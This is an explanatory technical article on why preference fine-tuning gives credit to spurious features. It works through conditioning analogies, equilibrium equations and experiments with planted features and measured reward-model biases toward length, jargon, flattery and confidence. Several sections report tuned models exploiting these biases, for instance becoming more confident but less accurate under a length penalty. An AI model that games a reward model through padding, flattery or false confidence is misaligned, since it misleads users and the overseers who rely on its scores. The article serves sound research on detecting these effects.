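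In PPO, features compete in the critic, which normally learns by reducing its squared error. If its prediction is a weighted sum of features, this gives the Rescorla-Wagner update with the actual score as the outcome. The critic also makes earlier and later tokens compete for credit. Suppose a policy opens half its answers about storing eggs with a compliment. It gives the correct storage time in 90 per cent of those answers and 10 per cent of the others, and an answer scores 1 if the time is correct and 0 otherwise. An accurate critic predicts 0.5 at the start and 0.9 after the compliment, so the correct time then has an advantage of only 0.1. If every compliment were followed by the correct time, that advantage would be zero.

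This resembles blocking by an earlier cue and follows from PPO's formula for the advantage. As with DPO's implicit token reward, the compliment's credit is accurate as a prediction under this policy. It becomes wrong if the policy later learns the storage time from other prompts while the critic's value estimates still depend on compliments.

Because all tokens share GRPO's baseline, it creates no competition between them. Features can still compete in the reward model that supplies the scores.

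Later in training, GRPO may do the opposite of blocking. Once every response in a group opens with a compliment, the compliment no longer affects the advantages. Dividing by the spread of the scores then magnifies the remaining score differences, such as those due to accuracy.

### The weights at the end of training

The updates above describe single steps. Moya and colleagues also calculate where the weights settle, for a log-linear policy, in which a response's probability is proportional to e^(θ · φ). The features are fixed and training changes only their weights, so DPO reduces to logistic regression on feature differences. They also assume that margins stay small. The average gradient is then zero when

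Σ θ = (2/β) μ

where θ is now the change in the weights since the reference model. The vector μ contains the mean feature differences, so its entry for length is positive if preferred responses are longer on average. The matrix Σ contains the second moments. Its diagonal entries are the mean squares of the feature differences, and the other entries, the cross-moments, are the means of their products. A positive cross-moment means that two features tend to favour the same response.

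Theorem 4.1 in the paper covers spurious features that have a nonzero mean difference or a nonzero cross-moment with a causal feature. If Σ is invertible, these features get nonzero weight unless two terms cancel exactly. Weight can reach them in two ways. The first, which Moya and colleagues call mean bias, occurs when the feature is more common in preferred responses. The second, leakage, occurs when a correlation with a causal feature shifts some weight to the spurious one, even if it is equally common in preferred and rejected responses.

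The equation doesn't depend on the number of samples. More pairs from the same source improve the estimates of μ and Σ but don't change their true values. The KL penalty strength β appears only in the factor 2/β, so increasing it shrinks causal and spurious weights by the same proportion. The paper's appendix shows that the equation also covers a reward model with fixed features, which corresponds to β = 1 and a reference of zero. The equation also gives the equilibrium of the Rescorla-Wagner rule, averaged over trials, for an outcome worth 2/β. This last step is again a short inference.

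### A worked example with two features

Let accuracy be the causal feature and length the spurious one. Both have a second moment of 1, their cross-moment is 0.5, and the mean difference in accuracy is 0.12. Solving the equation gives length a weight of (μ_s − 0.5 × 0.12) / 0.75, where μ_s is the mean difference in length. All weights in the table are in units of 2/β.

| Mean difference in length | Weight of accuracy | Weight of length | Weight of length if it were the only feature |
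|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.093 | 0.053 | 0.10 |
| 0.06 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0 |

In the first row, length gets about half the weight it would have had alone, as an overshadowed cue does. In the second row, preferred answers are longer on average, but accuracy fully accounts for the difference, so length ends with zero weight, which resembles blocking. In the third row, preferred and rejected answers have the same average length, although accurate answers tend to be long. Accuracy alone would therefore predict too many wins for long answers, and training corrects this by giving length a negative weight. Comparing average lengths would show no preference, yet the trained model would favour short answers.

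Length gains weight at first even in the second row. The margins are zero at the start of training, so the first step is proportional to μ and gives length half as much weight as accuracy (0.06 against 0.12). If training continues in very small steps, the weight on length peaks at 0.023, when the weight on accuracy is 0.074, and then declines. It drops to 0.01 only after training has run more than three times as long as it took to reach the peak. Stopping early therefore leaves the model with a preference for length that longer training on the same data would have removed.

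Moya and colleagues observed a similar rise and fall in a simulation with five causal and five spurious features, where only the causal features influenced the labels. The total spurious weight rose above the predicted value, then drifted down, but was still too high after 15,000 steps. They attribute the discrepancy to margins that had grown too large for the approximation to hold. The two-feature example shows that a temporary rise can also occur while margins are small, so longer training may have removed part of the excess.

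### Raters who judge by quality alone

*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post by the same team, states that spurious features get weight even if the preferences perfectly match the responses' true quality and the data are unlimited. This claim needs qualifying because the cancellation in the second row is less of a coincidence than the theorem's wording suggests.

Suppose raters look only at accuracy and, for any given difference in accuracy, the average difference in length is half as large. The mean difference in length is then half of 0.12, or 0.06, as in the second row. In general, the spurious weight cancels if the labels depend only on the causal feature and the spurious difference is, on average, proportional to the causal one. If the raters also follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the weight is zero at the optimum even for large margins, because the model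 then has the right form to fit their choices. None of this is in the paper, but it follows from the paper's equation and standard results on logistic regression.

The cancellation can fail badly when the proportions don't hold. In one example, one answer in each pair is more accurate by either one or three units, equally often, and the more accurate answer is always one unit longer. Raters pick the more accurate answer 55 per cent of the time, however large the difference. The chance of winning and the difference in length are then constant, while the difference in accuracy varies. Length therefore fits the choices perfectly, and the equation gives it all the weight and accuracy none, even though the raters judged only which answer was more accurate. More data of the same kind would not help.

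Raters may also simply like long answers, in which case the model reproduces their taste. The first row is what would result if raters gave length a little over half as much weight as accuracy. In the equation, this looks the same as other sources of mean bias. A reader of the post raised a more severe version of the problem, in which hurried judges label the data by how good an answer looks. Appearance is then the best available predictor of the labels, and the model should put nearly all its weight on it. This is a fault in the labels, not in how training distributes credit.

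### When spurious weight does harm

A spurious weight does no harm as long as the feature keeps its relation to quality. Moya and colleagues prove that, for small margins, the change in performance after deployment is approximately β/2 times the spurious weight times the change in the feature's mean difference. In the first row of the table, reversing the difference in length from 0.10 to −0.10 would cut the average lead of better answers by nearly two thirds.

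A further theorem splits the error after deployment into a part caused by limited data, which vanishes as the number of pairs grows, and a part caused by the change in the spurious feature, which stays the same. To illustrate this, the team trained linear models on 200 to 50,000 pairs and then reversed the spurious features. With more data, accuracy rose slightly on ordinary pairs but levelled off just below chance on reversed pairs.

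The labels in this experiment came from the causal features alone, so by the cancellation argument the model should have put little weight on the spurious ones. The spurious weight may have appeared because the team limited the total size of the weights. Under a tight limit, a model fits the data best by spreading weight over all correlated features, which has much the same effect as stopping training early.

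How far the theorems apply to language models depends mainly on whether preference fine-tuning reweights features a model already has. The team argues in its post that this may be roughly true of brief fine-tuning, because many features seem to correspond to directions in a network's internal representations, and changing their weights is probably the easiest way to reduce the loss. The team also acknowledges that training could instead change what a model believes or how it represents a feature. The theorems don't cover such changes, so for language models they provide hypotheses to test, such as that adding pairs of equally good responses with random labels will shrink spurious weights.

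### Gradient starvation

Moya's equilibrium doesn't depend on which feature the model learned first, because an invertible Σ allows only one solution. Real training often stops well before equilibrium, and then the order matters. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for one consequence, in which the most common features in a data set can prevent a network from learning rarer but equally informative ones. The analysis covers networks that sort examples into two classes, under strong assumptions. In the simplest case, if one class is nine times as common as the other, the network reaches a given level of confidence on it in about a ninth of the time.

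*Gradient Starvation* (2020) explains how this happens. The network first learns a feature that is easy to learn. Once it correctly classifies the examples containing that feature, their gradients shrink, which leaves little gradient for learning the other features in those examples. In the paper's formal definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. A feature's strength depends on how large it is and how widely it occurs in the data. The main theorem is that starvation occurs between two weakly coupled features of unequal strength in a network so wide that it behaves almost linearly.

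The team demonstrated the effect with a small network and points on a plane. At first, the network needed both coordinates to separate the classes, and it learned a curved boundary. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a narrow gap separated the classes along the horizontal coordinate alone. The network now ignored the vertical coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not change this. Penalising the size of the network's outputs did change it, because the penalty kept the dominant feature from growing so large.

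Starvation can help when the dominant feature is the right one, because ignoring the weaker features keeps the network from fitting noise. The theorem predicts that the network learns strong features at the expense of weak ones, whether or not the strong ones are spurious. A spurious feature such as length may be stronger than accuracy because it is present in every pair.

Moya and colleagues write that theories of this kind don't extend to preference optimisation, because it compares pairs instead of classifying single examples. For a linear model this obstacle seems small. The 2020 theorem uses the same logistic loss as the Bradley-Terry formula, and the features of an example can be replaced with the feature differences of a pair. Starvation should then occur in reward models and in DPO, although this extension is an inference and the theorem still covers only nearly linear networks. Xie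 and colleagues later came closer to practice by measuring unequal gradients in actual reward models, but they did not test whether one feature kept another from being learned.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule inside attention layers

The Rescorla-Wagner rule also appears in the architecture of some language models. An attention layer lets a model use earlier parts of a text when it processes the current token. Some newer designs, called linear attention, store information about those earlier parts in a memory of fixed size and update it with each token. Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, proves that the update in one such design, DeltaNet, is identical to the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The layer's keys correspond to the cues, its values to the outcomes, and its memory to the associative strengths.

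Plain linear attention has no error term. It strengthens every association between things that occur together, and Qiao proves that it shows no blocking. Softmax attention, the standard kind in language models, keeps all past tokens instead of a summary and does not match any of the conditioning rules. Qiao also trained small models on a general association task and found much stronger blocking with DeltaNet's rule than with plain linear attention.

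These results concern what a model learns from the text in its context while its weights stay fixed. As Qiao points out, they don't describe how preference fine-tuning changes the weights. Features can still compete during DPO in a model with softmax attention, because that competition comes from the loss.

One of Qiao's theorems nevertheless suggests that the order of preference data can matter. Suppose a learner first sees cues A and B together before an outcome, and then A alone before the same outcome. If A and B don't overlap, the Rescorla-Wagner rule does not change B's strength in the later trials, because B is absent from them. A learner that fits all past trials at once lowers B's strength from one half to zero, since A alone is now enough to predict the outcome in every trial. Moya's equilibrium is like this second learner's solution. By this reasoning, pairs that differ in accuracy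 but not in length should reduce a model's weight on length if the trainer mixes them with the original data, but may leave it unchanged if the trainer uses them in a separate, later stage.

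## Training experiments with planted spurious features

According to the equations for preference losses, a feature gains weight faster the more it differs between the two responses. Researchers can test this with planted features, because they control how the feature correlates with the preference labels in training and can remove that correlation in the test.

A 2026 study of feature strength used 37 features of text, each with two values, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, and true or false claims. The study took two features at a time and trained a model to sort passages into classes X and Y, which differed in both. In one pairing, every X passage was code with Spanish text and every Y passage was English prose, so language and code predicted the label equally well. The model was then tested on Spanish prose and English code. If it put Spanish prose in class X, it had learned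 to classify by language.

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each had the intended values. The passages in both classes covered the same topics. The main model trained was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The study ran each of the 663 usable feature pairs in both directions (Spanish with code, then Spanish with prose), for a total of 1,326 contests.

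### One strength for each feature

The study measured each contest in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the model gives one label over the other. A value of 0 means even odds, and a value of 5 means about 150 to 1. Averaged over the two kinds of test passage, the log-odds show how strongly the model follows one feature rather than the other. The study then looked for a single strength s for each feature, such that

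result of A against B ≈ s_A − s_B

The study's fitted strengths work like chess ratings. When fitted without one pair, they predicted that pair's winner correctly 92.4 per cent of the time. When A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C in 98.4 per cent of cases.

Language and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false claim, were among the weakest. Language and leetspeak show in nearly every word, whereas a model can recognise a lie only if it knows the facts. All three weak features were stronger in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model, and harmful advice gained the most, but they mostly remained among the weakest.

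One test set emotional tone against lying. The model gave odds of about 270 to 1 that a flat-toned passage belonged with the unemotional ones, although every sentence in it was false (for example, that underground engines cause the tides). Kamin's rats learned less about a noise when it was quieter, and intensity had some effect here too. Making the losing feature more extreme moved the result towards it by 3.7 on average, which reversed 58 per cent of the near-ties but none of the contests with a gap of 10 or more.

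The study also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations without changing the model. Their behaviour has a neat explanation. Suppose the first feature shifts the average activations by a vector a, and the second by b. The training classes then differ along a + b. A test passage with only the first feature is shifted by a − b, and its score along the learned direction is

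(a − b) · (a + b) = |a|² − |b|²

The feature with the larger shift dominates, and its strength is the square of that shift. The update for a reward model with fixed features contains the same square, so the probe results support that part of the theory.

Fine-tuned models followed the rule less closely. The rank correlation between a feature's strength and its shift was 0.63 for activations averaged over the passage and 0.85 for activations at the last token before the answer. Exact markers, such as a fixed opening sentence or a single emoji, often had a much stronger effect in fine-tuning than expected from their average activations. "Good question!" is a marker of this kind, so it may absorb more credit than a probe would indicate, though this is an inference from the planted markers.

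These experiments show which competing feature the model relies on more, but demonstrating overshadowing would also require training on each feature alone and showing that the model learns it less strongly when the other is present. Two features of similar strength did not reliably share the credit. In about 40 per cent of near-tied training runs, the model gave nearly every passage the same label and used neither feature.

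### Naming the intended feature

The study next put a definition of one feature into the prompt and told the model to ignore every other property of the text. For example, numerical density was defined as whether the passage contained many specific figures. Compared with a neutral prompt of the same structure, this moved fine-tuned models towards the named feature in the large majority of 1,326 tests. It usually helped when the named feature had been losing, which is the case that matters to a trainer. Models moved away from some of the strongest features when the prompt named them, perhaps because those features had little left to gain. In the 27-billion-parameter model, naming the feature worked even when that feature was lying.

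The definition hardly changed the probe results. The instruction apparently changed how the fine-tuned model used its representation of the passage, but had little effect on the representation itself. A model can therefore detect one feature and still rely on another.

Adding counterexamples, in which the two features disagreed and the label followed the weaker one, also helped. Their number mattered more than their share of the data. In another test, the model was trained on three of the four combinations of features and tested on the fourth. For example, Spanish prose was added to the training data with the label for prose, and the model was tested on English code. This shifted the model towards the intended feature for nearly every pair of features, and it handled the missing combination correctly in 69 per cent of cases. It generally failed when the gap in strength was above about 12.7,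 mostly where the intended feature was related to safety, such as lying.

### Reversals when the correlation changes direction

For some pairs of features, the direction of the correlation affected which one the model learned, which wouldn't happen if each feature had a fixed strength. When confident passages were happy and hedged ones were sad, the fine-tuned model learned mood, but when the moods were swapped, it learned confidence. The learned feature also changed with the direction of the correlation when sycophancy was paired with hedging or with the use of parentheses.

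Reversals were more common when the two features had related representations, but the study found no rule that predicted them. Nearly all of them occurred in fine-tuning, which the formula for probes may explain. In a probe, reversing the correlation changes the learned direction to a − b and the test passage to a + b, so their product stays the same even if a and b overlap. Fine-tuning also changes the representations, so the product can change.

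The reversals limit how well a ranking of features can predict which ones receive spurious credit. Rats learn to associate taste with illness and light with shock, so a cue's salience depends on the outcome. In a language model, a feature's strength can depend on which feature it is paired with and on which value of that feature it appears with.

### The same ranking in reward models and DPO

Most of the contests used ordinary classification, but an appendix reports smaller checks with preference training on an earlier set of 21 features. In these checks, reward models learned from comparisons in which quality and style varied together. The style features that won the classification contests also dominated the reward models.

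The study used DPO to teach a model to behave one way on one class of passage and another way on the other, such as cheerful and gloomy. It then separated the features and checked which one controlled the behaviour. On a scale where 1 means that the behaviour always follows the classifier's chosen feature and 0 means no relation, DPO scored 0.80, which corresponds to following that feature about 90 per cent of the time. Ordinary supervised training scored 0.81. These figures cover only pairs with a clear difference in strength, and only features of the passage in the prompt, so they don't show which part of a response DPO would reinforce.

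The ranking was also similar in other model families, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.92 between the fine-tuning results for Qwen3-1.7B and those for four other models. However, with six correlated features instead of two, the probe and fine-tuning results only partly agreed.

AI agents did most of the coding for the study, and its author spot-checked the results without reviewing the code closely. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but puts the chance that the overall story is right at around 80 per cent. The author worries most about how the models generated the passages. Several methods and models support the broad ranking, so it deserves more confidence than the position of any single feature.

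### Extractability and counterexamples in GPT-2

An earlier experiment found a similar bias in reinforcement learning. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, used PPO to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue film reviews. Positive continuations scored higher if the prompt contained a target feature, and negative ones scored higher if it didn't. In one task the target was a high rating out of ten, and the spurious feature was the word "review" after the rating. At first the two always occurred together.

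The team measured extractability by minimum description length. They trained a probe to detect a feature and calculated how many bits it would take to transmit the correct labels and the probe to someone who already had the texts. If the probe learns quickly, the labels take few bits, so a small total means the feature is easy to extract. They then added counterexamples, prompts with the spurious feature but not the target, until the policy scored well on such prompts.

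| Target feature | Spurious feature | Bits for target | Bits for spurious feature | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces | 159 | 897 | None |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 174 | 113 | 1% |
| High rating | The word "review" | 207 | 117 | 5% |
| Even number of spaces | Dash at the start | 907 | 171 | 50% |

The harder the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the more counterexamples the policy needed. In the last row, at 50 per cent counterexamples, scores fell sharply on prompts that contained both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the policy had learned to write negative text every time, which scores highly on the counterexamples because they lack the target. GPT-2 therefore stopped relying on the dash at 50 per cent, but it probably hadn't learned to count spaces.

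The percentages may not transfer to other data sets either. Every run of this task used 24,576 prompts, so 1 per cent always meant about 246 counterexamples, and the experiment couldn't show whether their share or their number mattered. The later finding that the number matters suggests that a larger data set might need a smaller share. Cruz and colleagues also tested only one pair of features at a time and excluded runs in which PPO failed to find a good policy.

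The planted features were in the prompts, where they served as cues for when a behaviour would be rewarded. The experiment shows which cue came to control the policy's behaviour. It doesn't show whether a policy rewarded for a good answer would learn to repeat an irrelevant phrase from that answer.

### Planted words and dates in responses

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) came closer to that question in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* by planting most of their patterns in the responses. They compared three methods on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good responses, DPO trains it on comparisons between good and bad responses, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains it on responses individually labelled good or bad. The planted pattern appeared in either 10 or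 90 per cent of the training data. The table gives average accuracy at 10 and then 90 per cent for three of the nine patterns.

| Pattern in the preferred responses | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions contain a certain common word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Answers about a document contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Answers about a document are all "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

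Adding an irrelevant word or date to the preferred responses barely changed accuracy with any method tested. Training on "no answer" greatly reduced accuracy, especially with SFT, but that pattern removes the correct answers, while the added word or date leaves them in place.

Shuieh and colleagues interpret these results as differences in robustness between the methods. But accuracy is a poor measure of how much credit a planted feature absorbed, because a model could learn to put a pointless date in every answer without losing accuracy. The team did not report how often the trained models used the planted words.

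The training settings also differed. SFT made three passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO made one pass at 0.000003. DPO may have seemed more stable partly because it changed the models less.

### The missing blocking experiment

No published experiment appears to have applied Kamin's two-stage blocking design to preference fine-tuning. The feature-strength contests introduce both features at once, and Cruz and colleagues mix their counterexamples into the data from the start. Neither shows whether learning one feature first prevents a model from learning a second.

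Researchers could first train a reward model to prefer longer answers, using pairs of equal accuracy. That model and a copy that skipped this step would then train on pairs in which the better answer is both longer and more accurate. If the learned preference for length blocks learning about accuracy, the first model should show a weaker preference for accuracy than the copy when answers are equally long.

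A further test could use DPO. Blocking should occur if the second stage keeps the original reference model, and mostly disappear if the tuned model becomes the new reference, because that resets the margins. Both predictions follow from the formulas, but a real network may also change how it represents length or accuracy between the stages.

### Random rewards and existing habits

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. In one condition, a coin toss decided whether each response scored 1 or 0, so the score had no connection to the response. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4 per cent. Rewarding selected wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct ones raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards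 or got worse.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the Qwen model's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, it did so in 65 per cent of them, although it couldn't run the code. It was right in 60.9 per cent of the answers with code and in 28 per cent of the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6 per cent, although the rewards didn't depend on whether the model wrote code.

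To test whether the code itself helped, the team made the model begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python. Accuracy rose by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered the accuracy of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4 points, so a habit that random rewards amplify can help one model and hurt another.

The cause of the amplification is in dispute, because the expected update from random scores should be zero. One possible cause is clipping, which stops PPO and GRPO from moving a token's probability further once it has changed by a set amount. After the probability passes a limit of, say, 20 per cent in either direction, only updates that move it back still apply. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping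 can push this token up but never down. A token at 0.5 can pass either limit, so the upward and downward effects roughly cancel.

When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer produced a steady rise in code or accuracy, though single runs still improved or got worse by chance. They had left the exact mechanism open in the first version of their paper, but proposed clipping as the explanation in the February 2026 revision. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the clipping bias makes a model's answers less varied but is too small to teach it anything. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama models and QwQ, a reasoning model. They propose that random rewards do less damage to an accurate model because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

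Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to test contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's original training text. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 per cent of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer test, the Qwen model completed none. When the team trained it on freshly generated arithmetic, correct rewards produced steady gains and random ones did not. The chat format used in the test had also lowered the model's starting score on MATH-500, so part of the apparent gain came from the model getting used to the format.

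Contamination can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that training with random rewards improved OLMo 2 on synthetic arithmetic. They compared a version from the end of general pretraining with one trained slightly further, into a stage with more high-quality and task-focused text. Both learned from the same recorded responses and the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the responses came from the earlier version, the later version gained an average of 4.5 points, against 0.6 for the earlier one. When they came from the later version, it gained 13.7 points, against 2.9.

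The two versions used identical responses and rewards, so the quality of these can't explain why one gained more. Luck strongly affected the averages, though. In the group that gained 4.5 points, one run rose from 13.5 to 80 per cent, so the other 15 gained less than half a point on average.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs improved its score on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23 per cent. A random string has no answer, so the successful runs must have strengthened something more general, such as a way of setting out a solution.

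A review of noisy rewards, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), calls the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The explanations are also partly compatible. Training can amplify only what a model's existing habits allow, and clipping and chance may determine which of those habits it amplifies.

Preference fine-tuning can also involve nearly random scores, when GRPO enlarges tiny differences between equally good responses. An increase in a habit after training therefore doesn't by itself prove that the raters or the reward model favoured it. Comparing the trained model with one trained on shuffled scores would help to show whether the increase came from their preferences or from near-random scores.

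### From planted features to natural ones

In most of these experiments, a planted feature is either present or absent, and the researcher chooses how closely it correlates with the label. Natural features are numerous and vary in degree. A compliment can take many forms, some sincere and useful, and may appear in a response that is also long, confident and neatly formatted. The weaker agreement in the test with six features suggests that results from competing pairs may not reliably predict what happens when many features occur together.

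Experimenters who plant a feature also know in advance that it is spurious. Whether a natural feature such as friendliness is spurious depends on the prompt and on what the trainer wants, and no training experiment can determine that.

Planting a feature also cannot show how often responses with its natural counterpart win real comparisons. Leetspeak is one of the strongest features in the contests, but it will absorb almost no credit if hardly any response in the preference data uses it. Length differs in nearly every pair, so the model can learn to favor longer responses even if raters prefer them only slightly.

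## Measurements of existing reward models and tuned models

Length is a natural first feature to audit, because software can count it and almost every pair of responses differs in it. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on each of three preference datasets and used PPO to tune a 7-billion-parameter Llama model against each one. WebGPT contains long answers to questions, judged by people. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange and uses upvotes instead of raters. RLCD contains conversations in which a model wrote the better replies from one prompt and the worse replies from another.

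PPO made the responses longer in all three cases, for example from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT. To estimate how much of the gain in reward came from length, the team sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bin. They attributed the gain not explained by these within-bin differences to the shift towards longer responses.

| Data set | How often the longer answer won in the data | Correlation of length with score, same prompt | Share of reward gain due to longer responses |
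|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 98% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 47% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 73% |

The WebGPT responses from before and after training hardly overlapped in length, so the 98 per cent figure is based on few comparisons. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was still 85 per cent. These shares may overstate the role of length itself, since longer responses can also contain more information.

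WebGPT's data has the weakest preference for long answers, but its reward model's scores have the strongest correlation with length. This is probably because its labels were hard to predict from anything else. The WebGPT reward model agreed with only 61.5 per cent of the labels in test pairs, compared with 80 per cent for RLCD. When Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through training, the reward models' predictions stayed close to 50/50 on most of them. The confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. This resembles the experiments on relative validity, in which animals responded more to a light when the tones that accompanied it were poor predictors.

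Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded responses for approaching a target length. Language models acting as raters preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent for ordinary PPO. The gap between the two methods was just as small on the other data sets. The raters may favour length themselves, but that can't fully explain the result. The longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the answers trained for length, yet won only 48 per cent of the time. Rewarding length must have changed something else as well. The team suspects that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to fill the extra space with more descriptive text.

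Newer reward models don't all favour length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reward models on school mathematics, where a solution can become wordier without becoming more or less correct. Each problem had a correct solution (171 words on average), a wrong one (184 words) and a wordy version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct one is wordy. The oldest model did no better than chance when both solutions were of ordinary length, but usually chose the correct one when it was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

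The developers of these newer models had selected their training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think such efforts can overcorrect. One possible cause is that length gets a negative weight when accurate answers tend to be long but preferred and rejected answers have the same average length. Nobody appears to have checked whether this happened in these models.

### Correlation with the score and reliance on a feature

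Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, tended to give longer responses higher scores on RewardBench 2, a broad set of test responses, with a rank correlation of 0.27, but it is in the group that penalised wordy solutions. Both results can be true because a correlation across natural responses also reflects other features that tend to accompany length.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts whose posters had been judged by other users to be in the wrong. Flattering responses, which took the poster's side, were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for model and prompt. A reward model that penalised this flattery and ignored length would therefore give longer responses higher scores in this collection.

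Pooling answers to different prompts can also make the correlation between length and score misleading. Suppose a reward model gives about 5 points to answers to essay questions and about 2 to answers to trivia questions, and deducts a little for every extra word. Essay answers are longer, so length and score correlate positively across all the answers, even though each extra word lowers the score.

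Lamparth and colleagues found a real case of this when they retested a published length correction. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, all four newer reward models had negative correlations after the correction, and three of these were stronger than before. Preference pairs and GRPO groups contain only responses to the same prompt, so the correlations within prompts matter more for training.

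### Edits that change one property at a time

A more direct test of reliance is to edit one property of a response and see whether the score changes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for five properties, with 100 questions for each. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the property, then rewrote the result to remove it. The team compared these two rewrites, leaving out the original, so that both answers showed the same traces of rewriting.

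Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The vagueness questions were about language processing research, so the paper's authors judged those pairs themselves. The four reward models were all trained on the same preference dataset.

| Property added | People who preferred the edited answer | Reward models that preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
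| Vagueness | Much lower than the reward models | About 61% |
| List structure | About the same as the reward models | 89.5% |
| Flattery | About 50% | Slightly lower |

When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters in a sample of the training data chose that answer 54.4 per cent of the time. People chose it much less often when jargon was the only difference between the answers. In ordinary answers, jargon probably comes with expertise, which people value. The reward models seem to have learned to reward the jargon itself, as one would expect from mean bias.

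Reward models and people chose flattering answers about equally often, but they disagreed on 40.6 per cent of the pairs. Commercial language models used as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering answer 75 to 85 per cent of the time. Trainers who replace human raters with such judges may therefore introduce a preference for flattery that their users don't share.

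With about 100 pairs per property, each of the human rates could be off by roughly ten percentage points. The instruction for the length edit was to make the answer longer and change nothing else, so the extra words added little information. The result shows that people dislike padding, but it is weaker evidence of how they judge long answers that contain more information.

Fein and colleagues tested the effect of confidence with similar edits, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers. All five reward models scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in choosing it by an average of 22.6 per cent.

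Another test used only questions that the reward model got right when the user did not suggest an answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. The models also had two smaller biases, one related to the position of the correct answer in a list and the other to how closely a text resembled the style of particular language models.

A reward model's aversion to hedging can matter more when training also penalizes length. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using one of the reward models from these tests and subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token. Under the strongest penalty, average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Training without the penalty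 changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

The researchers conclude that the pressure to score well had moved from length to confidence. This resembles the animal experiments in which a weaker cue gained strength after the stronger one lost it, but the mechanism is different because the reward model learned nothing new. Brevity may also directly explain part of the change, since hedges take up words.

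Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test responses can rule out such a shift. The shift depends on which responses the policy is already likely to write, and a fixed set doesn't contain that information.

### Features that raters may really value

The edits for list structure cast doubt on calling such features spurious. People and reward models both preferred the structured version about nine times out of ten, and the edits were meant to change only the structure. By the raters' standard, structure made these answers better. A trainer who wants flowing prose could still call it spurious, but the fault would then lie in the choice of raters or their instructions.

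Length is harder to classify because a better response sometimes needs more words, such as an explanation that covers an important exception. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the true quality of a response doesn't depend on it once the prompt and all the other features are fixed. They point out that preference data alone can't fully reveal which features are spurious.

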